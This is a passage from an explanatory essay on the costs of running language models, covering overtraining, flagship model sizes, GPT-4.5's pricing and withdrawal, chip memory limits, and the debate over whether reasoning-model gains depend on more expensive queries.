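| 1 trillion | $3.70 | $11 | $111 |

According to *Chiplet Cloud*, a chip's utilisation can fall to 1% when it serves only about four users at a time. Companies also have to keep spare chips for busy hours, and long conversations take up memory that could otherwise be used to serve more users. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer begins, which adds to the cost of the query.

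Speed also costs money. To generate text faster, a company divides the model among several chips so that each has fewer weights to move, but the chips must exchange results several times in every layer. Beyond some number of chips, these exchanges add more time than the division saves. Under optimistic assumptions, Erdil calculates a maximum of 966 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B on 11 H100s and 56 tokens a second for GPT-4 on 173 H100s. The time per token grows roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a larger model is slower however much the company spends.

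Prices for open models give a rough check, because their sizes are public and many companies compete to run them. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips charged $0.90 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second. That price was around three and a half times the floor in the table. Erdil estimates the providers' prices were less than twice what they paid for the chips, so a good part of the gap was probably the cost of generating tokens quickly.

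### Smaller models, trained for longer

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) calculates that the cost per token of a compute-optimal model grows with about the square root of its training budget. Using a hundred times the training compute therefore makes every query about ten times as expensive for as long as the model is in use.

A developer that expects many queries can avoid part of this cost by overtraining. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fix the prediction error they want and look for the cheapest way to reach it over the model's whole life. They minimise

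6·N·D_train + 2·N·D_use

where D_train is the number of training tokens and D_use is the number of tokens users will ever send or receive. Both terms grow with N, but only the first grows with D_train. The more people use the model, the more it pays to cut N and make up for it with extra text.

In one example from "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal", a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for users. The developer would use the least total compute by training a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text. Training this smaller model takes about 29% more compute, but each token takes 55% less compute to produce, so the total for training and use falls by 28%. The saving in money may be larger, because chips usually do less useful work per hour when answering than when training.

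Overtraining works only if small models keep improving with more text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that error kept falling even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal model. They also found that the usual formula, fitted to ordinary training runs, overestimates the benefit of extra text at such high ratios, so its recommendations for very small models are probably too optimistic. The method also requires a company to estimate its future traffic before training, and few companies foresaw the demand that followed ChatGPT.

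Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion. Both models have 70 billion parameters, so training the newer one took about seven and a half times as much compute, but generating each token of an answer takes the same amount of arithmetic.

### How large a model buyers will pay for

Overtraining lowers the cost of reaching a given quality, but how much quality a company should aim for depends on its customers. In the model that Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, propose, each buyer has a quality threshold and won't pay for anything below it. Raising quality brings more buyers over their thresholds, and this raises the price a company can charge. In one version of the model, the highest price anyone will pay for a token, minus the cost of its arithmetic, is

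ω·ln(a·n^α) − 2n/E

Here n is the size of the model and E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. The constant ω measures the strength of demand, while a and α describe how quality grows with size. The price rises with the logarithm of n, but the cost rises in proportion to n. Without training costs, the margin per token is largest at n = αωE/2. A bigger model would have higher quality but would earn less on each token. If E doubles, the size with the largest margin also doubles.

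Hao and Merrill find that the best model size still grows at most in proportion to E when training costs are included. Their theory assumes a monopoly, and it can't account for overtraining because, under its scaling law, extra text doesn't help unless the model grows too. But it explains how the quality of models on the market can plateau while better models are technically possible, because a company waits for cheaper arithmetic before it sells a larger model.

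They also conclude that training budgets are growing faster than this version of demand justifies, but they seem to have mixed up units. They compare growth of 5 times a year, which is Epoch's figure for training compute in FLOP, with a limit of 4.11 times a year, which they derived in dollars. They assume arithmetic gets cheaper by a factor of 1.37 a year, so fivefold growth in FLOP means spending grows about 3.65-fold, which is within the limit.

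### The models that shrank

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (December 2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion in total. If growth had continued as before, the largest models would have been approaching 10 trillion.

Neither company had published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a theoretical model of serving costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to run comfortably at that speed. He warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of two. It also depends on OpenAI's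 profit margin, which he had to guess.

Open models are better evidence because anyone can count their parameters. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. But comparing total parameters exaggerates the saving in arithmetic, because GPT-4 was sparse, meaning it used only some of its parameters for each token. *GPT-4.5*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, repeats rumours that GPT-4 had about 200 billion active parameters and GPT-4o as few as 60 billion. That would be a threefold reduction, compared with ninefold for total parameters.

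Erdil's main explanation is the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made overtraining worthwhile. It also encouraged distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Reasoning models generate so many tokens that companies had another reason to lower the cost of each one. Synthetic data was a further reason to keep models small, since a developer can spend compute on producing better training text instead of on a larger model.

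He also credits the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. This probably explains less of the change after GPT-4, because OpenAI had apparently already moved well beyond the old ratio of tokens to parameters. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* gives the reported figures for GPT-4 as 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, or about 46 tokens per active parameter.

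Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He calculated that 2024 hardware could run a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. He doubted that customers would pay that much, because the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person.

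### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 eleven weeks later, without giving its size. Outside experts estimated that it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2025), and Interconnects guessed 5 to 7 trillion, with about 600 billion active. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, wrote that it had used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's lowest estimate implies about three times as much.

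OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on its highest setting.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
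| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but it scored well below the much smaller o3-mini on science, mathematics and repairing software. Its clearest advantage was on questions of fact. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question.

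OpenAI didn't include the original GPT-4 in the comparison. On Epoch's index, GPT-4.5 scores about 11 points more than GPT-4, nearly as much as the 13-point gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But users had already seen nearly two years of smaller improvements, and o1, released two months earlier, scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5. Karpathy thought everything about GPT-4.5 was a little better in ways that were hard to point to, and remembered the same trouble finding clear examples when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5.

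GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times as much as GPT-4o. Even o1 cost only $15 and $60. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison (2025) had the model summarise a long online discussion, which took 154 seconds and cost $2.11. The same number of tokens would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices.

Computation alone doesn't explain such a price. If Interconnects' guess of 600 billion active parameters is right, computation cost at least about $2.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI charged almost 70 times that for output. Storing the weights was a bigger problem. Even at one byte each, 5 to 7 trillion parameters take up 5 to 7 TB, while a server with eight H100s has 0.64 TB of fast memory. A single copy would need 8 to 11 such servers, before counting the memory for users' conversations. Quartz reports that Altman called the model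 "giant" and "expensive" and said the company was "out of GPUs", so only developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got it at first.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep the model in its API, which developers use to build the model into their own products. On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most uses, each priced at $2 per million input tokens. A spokesperson told VentureBeat (2025) that individual users could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT.

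In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, several upset developers called GPT-4.5 the best model available and asked the company to raise its price instead of removing it. One used it to teach young people because it stayed encouraging while marking physics and maths accurately. People who post in such a thread are hardly typical customers, but their posts show that some buyers needed a level of quality that GPT-4.5 met and the cheaper models didn't.

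### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run mainly to the gains from reasoning training. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning training then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustrative example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training could match the performance from $200 million of ordinary pretraining. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

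According to Epoch, OpenAI lacked the time to apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Reasoning training needs many experiments and a stock of suitable problems, and every experiment takes longer on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Lohn told Transformer that the choice was a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference, which compete for the same chips.

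Epoch thinks OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, but it is unsure how much this mattered, because the company could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. The cost of serving a large model explains why a company would avoid selling it directly, but not why it would avoid training one to teach a smaller model. For GPT-5, the shortage of time and of chips for experiments seems the more important reason.

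### Failed scaling or an unaffordable model

GPT-4.5 became the standard example for people who thought scaling had stopped working. Interconnects had expected obvious gains from such a large model but found no clear jump in any measured ability. When Karpathy asked people online to choose between answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, they preferred the older GPT-4o in four of five rounds. Epoch believes OpenAI probably intended to release GPT-4.5 as GPT-5. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, its largest model, from developers within five months, which suggests that it was not clearly worth the money.

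tmychow argues that the model performed about as well as its compute should have allowed. The essay fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and extends it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 lands on or above the line. This is useful evidence, though an easier test than it first appears. Meta trained its main Llama 3 models on about the same amount of text, so the larger ones improved through size alone. GPT-4.5 probably had more text as well, and better post-training than Meta's models.

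The scaling formula also predicts a modest gain, since ten times the compute removes only about a third of the error above the floor. If that reduction were spread over every kind of question, users would notice a small improvement in everything, which is close to Karpathy's impression. The test results therefore favour the view that scaling worked.

Cost explains GPT-4.5's withdrawal better than failure does, but the expense of serving it was only part of the problem. Reasoning training offered more improvement for the same money in the areas developers pay for, such as programming. GPT-4.5 would have been worse at mathematics than o3-mini even at the same price. Its advantages were in factual knowledge and perhaps in conversation and writing, and few customers would pay 15 to 30 times more for those. Interconnects called it "ahead of its time" and expected models of its size to be common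 and fast within about a year, once companies had newer chips.

### More memory per linked system

The newer chips matter because they can share more memory at high speed. Inside a server of eight H100s, each chip can receive 450 GB a second from its neighbours, but between servers that drops to 50 GB. By Erdil's figures, each doubling of the number of servers involved also adds about 10 microseconds to every exchange of results. A model with 100 layers makes about 400 exchanges per token, so each doubling takes up 4 of the 20 milliseconds available for each token at 50 tokens a second.

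A company can avoid these delays if the whole model fits into one system of closely linked chips. Nesov, whose compute estimates appear above, compared the systems available in late 2025 and expected soon after:

| Linked system | Fast memory |
|---|---|
| Nvidia server with eight H100, H200 or B200 chips | 0.6 to 1.4 TB |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB |
| Google Trillium | 8 TB |
| Nvidia GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | 14 or 20 TB |
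| Google Ironwood, smallest version | 50 TB |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576, due in 2027 | 150 TB |

A model of the size guessed for GPT-4.5 would need about ten of the older Nvidia servers but would fill at most half of one NVL72, leaving the rest for users' conversations. Nesov concluded that Google and Anthropic could offer flagships with several trillion parameters in late 2025 because they could use the Google and Amazon systems. OpenAI had far more users and too few of the new Nvidia systems, so he expected it to keep a smaller flagship until mid to late 2026.

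One commenter objected that the Chinese company DeepSeek was already serving its V3 model efficiently on groups of 320 older chips spread over 40 servers. Erdil's paper also finds that efficient set-ups on Nvidia hardware seldom run out of memory and are constrained more by communication delays. OpenAI did serve GPT-4.5, though slowly and at a high price. Small linked systems therefore make large models slower and more expensive but don't rule them out, and larger linked systems help whether the main constraint is memory or communication delays.

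The known facts about the flagship models of 2026 fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's flagship at the start of the year, launched at $25 per million output tokens, a third of the previous Opus's price and a sixth of GPT-4.5's. Under the earlier assumptions, a sparse model that used one in eight of its 4 trillion parameters for each token would cost at least about $1.85 per million output tokens to run, so it could be profitable at $25. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when Nesov had expected the company to catch up, and trained it on the Grace Blackwell chips used in these larger Nvidia systems.

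But none of the three companies publishes the size of its flagship model. Nesov based his estimates partly on the size of model the hardware could serve, so they aren't independent evidence that the hardware made larger models possible. The price did fall, but better software, smaller margins or a smaller model could also have caused that.

Nesov expected the limit to return for larger models. Google's Ironwood systems would let Google and Anthropic serve models with tens of trillions of parameters from about the end of 2026. Nvidia's equivalent would not be available in large numbers until late 2028 or 2029. Until then, a company that depends on Nvidia might be able to train a model of that size but would have to ration it or charge far more for each query.

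## Whether reasoning models bought their gains with dearer queries

A larger model costs more per token, while a reasoning model costs more per query because it writes many more tokens before it answers. Test scores have risen fastest since reasoning models appeared, so it matters how much of that rise depends on extra spending on every query. Toby Ord thinks most of it does. He also thinks that the best AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, are becoming less affordable as they improve. Ryan Greenblatt and Epoch AI think he overstates the problem.

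### Why longer answers began to help

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so it can't do much work on a hard problem if it has to answer in the first few tokens. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more work and use each result in the next step. Earlier models also gained something from this, but their long chains often went wrong and rarely recovered, so much of the extra length was wasted.

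Reinforcement learning made the extra length useful. The developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check, has the model write many attempts at each, and adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Over many rounds, it learns habits that lead to right answers but use a lot of tokens, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working.

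A user can also use more compute by having a model attempt the same problem many times. AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved close to 0% of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million, according to METR's review of ways to measure ability (2026). Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out the right one. Research that METR cites found that, without an automatic check, voting among the attempts stops helping after several hundred. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a small model that uses its tokens well can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks, but the gains depend on the task and on how the system checks its answers.

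A reasoning model's score usually rises with the logarithm of the compute used per question. In the chart that OpenAI published with o1, a hundred times as much compute per question raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. That is about 30 points for each tenfold increase, so the second 30 points took far more additional compute than the first.

### A cost that more users can't spread

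Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model and another $100 million on answering queries. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, which would be $1 million here. If every answer became 30 times as long, answering the same queries would cost about $3 billion.

If new customers doubled the number of queries, the company would spread its $101 million training cost over twice as many queries, but its bill for answering them would also double. Ord adds that the major AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve their models than to train them.

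Few companies would face the full thirtyfold increase, because many questions don't need long reasoning and users can often choose a lower setting. But an agent's token use can grow faster than its number of steps. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests agents on judging scientific ideas, raised the limit on messages from 15 to 30 and then 50. Token use often grew faster than the limit, because the agents deliberated longer, used more tools and repeatedly updated their context.

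### How Ord divides the gains

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) compares two Anthropic models, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to measure how much of the improvement came from longer answers. Ord assumes that 3.7 was built from this version of 3.5.

He plots the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and draws a trend line through them. The older model falls slightly below this line. The vertical gap shows how much better the reasoning model would do with answers of the same length. He credits that part of the improvement to training and the rest to longer answers.

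| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's, and on GPQA Diamond they used more than ten times as many.

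Ord refined an earlier estimate from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer output. Epoch had estimated the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking. But even then the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the benefit of longer output was counted as an effect of training.

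The straight trend lines are a simplification, since no score can pass 100%. Ord says that longer answers still account for the larger share of the gains if S-curves are used instead. A bigger limitation is that he had data for only one pair of models from one company, at the start of the reasoning era. He says that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more important, which outsiders can't easily do because other improvements get mixed in.

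The percentages also depend on the order of the calculation. Ord adds the training first, at the old answer length, and then the extra length. If the untrained model were first allowed to write 30 times as much, it would probably gain little, because it hadn't learned to use the space, and nearly all the improvement would then be attributed to training. Both calculations are correct, but Ord's is more useful to a buyer because it shows how much of the gain remains if the buyer won't pay for longer answers, which on MATH is 6 of the 34 points.

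Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found some indirect support for his view. Progress had sped up on three measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. If recent progress depended on generous budgets, it should show up less on a test with such tight limits. But Epoch suggests that developers may not have trained for this kind of test, and only about a year of its results came from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up.

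### What reinforcement learning buys by itself

If companies could keep improving models through reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length, the cost per query wouldn't need to rise. Ord thinks this approach is very inefficient. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per question takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

He got this from the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart. The score rises from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in compute per question, but only from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. The training slope is about half as steep, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases in training instead of two.

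As a check, Ord used OpenAI's curve for o3 on another version of the same competition, where 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%. He also found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two other tests. That would fit if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but this is weaker support because OpenAI hasn't said how much GPT-5 had.

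The early gains nevertheless took little extra training compute, because reinforcement learning started as such a small part of training. By Ord's guess, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 raised total training compute by only about 9%. When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that companies could not scale reinforcement learning much further without large increases in total compute, and that they would have to rely more on longer answers.

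Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind the 10,000 figure thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the graphs show only a few points, and nobody outside the company knows the training details. The reply also cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable tests, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3.

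The result depends heavily on the slope, which determines the number of tenfold increases. If a better method doubled the slope, that number would halve, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Even without a better method, 10,000 is only a rough estimate. Straight lines through the endpoints of Ord's two training charts give factors from about 4,000 to 11,000, depending on the chart and on whether one measures gains in percentage points or in the odds of a right answer.

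Epoch thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small expense, and that methods have probably improved a lot since. That is plausible, but Epoch has no training curves from later models to confirm it. Epoch agrees with Ord that for tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens, using more tokens often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting the model use longer outputs.

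### What an agent costs per hour

In December 2025, Ord turned from the cost of single answers to the cost of whole tasks. METR's chart of time horizons shows the length of the tasks that agents can complete, but not what it costs to complete them. If cost grows faster than task length, the chart will include work that nobody would pay an agent to do.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's time horizon, divided by the hours a human needs for that task. He used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR runs models until they stop improving, and often well beyond.

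Each curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ord looked for the point where the model's hourly cost is lowest, which he calls its sweet spot, and compared the cost there with the cost of longer tasks. The table gives his figures, and each as a share of the $120 an hour he reads off the chart for a human software engineer.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 at its sweet spot (0.3%) | |
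| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot (0.3%) | $13 where its final plateau begins (11%) |
| GPT-5 | About $13 on 45-minute tasks (11%) | $120 on 2-hour tasks (100%) |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot (33%) | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks (290%) |

GPT-5 spent about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, so the cost rose about 25-fold while the task length less than tripled. An agent also fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. If a customer can recognise failures and retry with the same chance of success each time, a success costs on average twice as much as an attempt. For GPT-5 that would be around $480 for work a human does for $240.

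Models on the chart with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord listed several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covers only a few models, and he didn't fit a trend or plot the costs against release dates. METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to be estimates based on o1, and he thought they might be several times too high. Some models also gave their answers only at the last moment, which distorts the ends of their curves. When a reader later questioned the data, Ord replied that the data were enough to raise the question but not really to answer it.

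The missing release dates matter most. OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after o3. Near the top of their ranges, GPT-5 cost about a third as much per hour as o3, even though its task was longer. On 45-minute tasks, GPT-5 cost $13 an hour, about a third of o3's lowest cost at any task length. An error in the estimated prices would probably affect both models. So in the clearest comparison of one company's successive models, the hourly cost fell. Longer tasks may coincide with higher costs on Ord's chart partly because it mixes models from companies with very different costs.

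### Longer tasks or more spending on the same task

Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in February 2026 that people were using "inference scaling" for two different things. An agent's bill can rise because it takes on a bigger task, for which a human would also charge more, or because it uses more compute on a task of the same size. In his view, only the second brings agents closer to being too expensive to use.

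Suppose an agent spends $6 on a task that would take a human one hour and cost $120. Its successor spends $24 on a task that would take a human four hours and cost $480. The agent's cost has quadrupled, but it is still 5% of the human's. If the successor had spent $240 instead, its cost would be 50% of the human's, and if cost and task length grew by the same factors again, the next agent would cost more than the human.

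Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* measures cost as a share of what a human would cost for the same task. Greenblatt expects that an agent, like a human, can at first complete a task about twice as long with twice the budget, but that its returns fall beyond some length. On tasks that are easy to check, he thinks doubling the length might then take eight times the compute, which would quadruple the cost relative to a human's. A more capable model can handle longer tasks before its returns start to fall.

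He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from agents doing longer tasks at a similar share of human cost. He made an exception for results such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models probably learned to make good use of much more compute relative to human cost. This is his judgement of what happened, and the charts in his post use invented data to illustrate the idea.

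The distinction affects only part of Ord's case. He compares the two Claude models on the same problems, so the extra tokens there are more spending on the same task. His hourly cost also accounts for task length, since he divides by the hours a human would need. Dividing that cost by the human hourly wage gives the share Greenblatt wants. The two mainly disagree about whether that share is rising from one generation to the next. The results for o3 and GPT-5 support Greenblatt, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

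METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares several newer agents with humans by estimating the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. METR considers this estimate very uncertain.

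METR spent more than $10,000 on the agents and found horizons between zero and about $3,000. When it rechecked the results, it found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved training speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is hard to explain the newer models' gains by extra spending alone, because the older models couldn't match them even with a large budget.

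All the agents still stopped finding useful improvements early. METR argues that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so paying it to continue once it has found those brings little. In most runs, around 70 to 90% of the cost went on experiments rather than the agent's tokens, and METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. But it doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised the agents' maximum improvement. The Decoder notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer compute steps.

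### How long a high price lasts

Epoch's main objection to Ord is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, by a factor of five to ten a year on its very rough estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate, but also found that much of the progress on difficult tests had required more expensive models.

One of Epoch's examples is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, needed about 43 million output tokens to reach it. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

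At these rates, a task that first costs ten times what a customer is willing to pay becomes affordable after 12 to 17 months. Ord had expected people to wait for prices to fall, but he thought the wait would get longer because each new ability would arrive at a higher price. Epoch's figures show that a particular ability doesn't stay expensive, but they don't show whether the newest abilities cost more at launch than earlier ones did.

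Epoch also warns that the cost of a given level of performance may fall more slowly outside tests. Developers often cut costs through distillation, and distilled models tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents, however well they imitate larger ones.

In February 2026, a participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* asked Ord whether steady progress through the end of the year would count against his view. He replied that he expected perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He said reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. METR's time horizons might also keep rising partly because of higher spending, since they don't account for cost.

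The best score on Epoch's capabilities index kept rising at about its usual rate in 2026. This doesn't settle whether the gains came from more expensive queries either, because the index sets no limit on the cost of running a model.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how language models' scores change with spending. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests: three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also used earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks, which covered an overlapping group of ten models.

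Each model's token limit per attempt ranged from 5 million to 30 million across the five main tests. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and when its memory filled up, it wrote a summary and continued. Half the runs gave the model feedback after each submission, either whether it was right or how many points it had earned, and the rest gave no feedback.

The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level to the largest tested. The last column converts this gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens, to make tests with different budgets comparable.

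| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 |
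| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 |

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. More than 600 times that amount barely changed their scores.

The average gain on Terminal-Bench was almost as small, but its largest budget was only 37% above the upper end of the usual range. All six models were still improving at that limit, and the gain per tenfold increase in budget was close to FrontierMath's. These figures are rough because the gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath results come from just twelve problems. Most models were also still improving at the largest budgets on the cybersecurity tasks.

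McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the limit, or less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling. A curve can meet this definition for different reasons. On one long cybersecurity exercise, the oldest and newest models both levelled off. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the exercise. A time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten a curve.

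HealthBench shows that extra tokens can raise a score when used one way but not another. Models gained about 14 points between their first submission and their best. A model gave at least one above-median answer 50% of the time with one long attempt, and 78% of the time with ten short attempts that used the same total number of tokens.

However, these figures count the best answer, and a patient or doctor may not know which one that is. Models often reached a good answer on HealthBench and then moved away from it, so their results were considerably worse when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. Choosing better between answers might therefore improve the results more than longer reasoning.

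The study also compares model generations at the same budget. Newer models solved more tasks on every test, and on all but HealthBench they solved the tasks within their reach more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving with larger budgets. More tokens alone would therefore not have raised an older model's performance to that of a newer one.

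Newer models needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six tests in this part of the study, but showed no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath did become much cheaper in Epoch's example, but Epoch compared a small model on a high setting with a later, larger one on a low setting, whereas McFadyen and colleagues ran every model on a high setting and tested few problems. A user may be able to save tokens by choosing a lower setting on a newer model, even if that model at full effort uses as many as older ones did.

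A plateau in a test score is therefore always specific to a budget and a set of rules. METR makes a similar point in its review. A single score is enough when performance levels off at a low budget, as on HealthBench. When performance keeps rising with the budget, a single score partly reflects how much money the tester let the model spend.

### What the data settle

Ord is right that the first reasoning models lost most of their improvement on the mathematics and science tests he examined if the user wouldn't pay for longer answers. His evidence comes from one pair of models, but Epoch accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer output.

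Larger token budgets don't explain the gains of the generations that followed. With equal budgets, newer models solve problems that older ones don't, and the older ones often stop improving long before they run out of tokens. Newer models still need large budgets to perform at their best, so users who can afford only short answers will see less of the progress.

The evidence that agents are getting more expensive relative to people is weak. Ord's chart shows that each agent becomes very expensive near the limit of its ability, which is a good reason to distrust time horizons as a guide to what businesses will buy. It doesn't show that each generation costs more per hour than the last.

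Nobody outside the companies can tell how much further reinforcement learning will improve models at a fixed answer length. Ord's estimate and Epoch's doubts about it rest on the same few published curves. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by republishing its o1 chart with numbers on the axes.

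## How fast the price of a given quality falls

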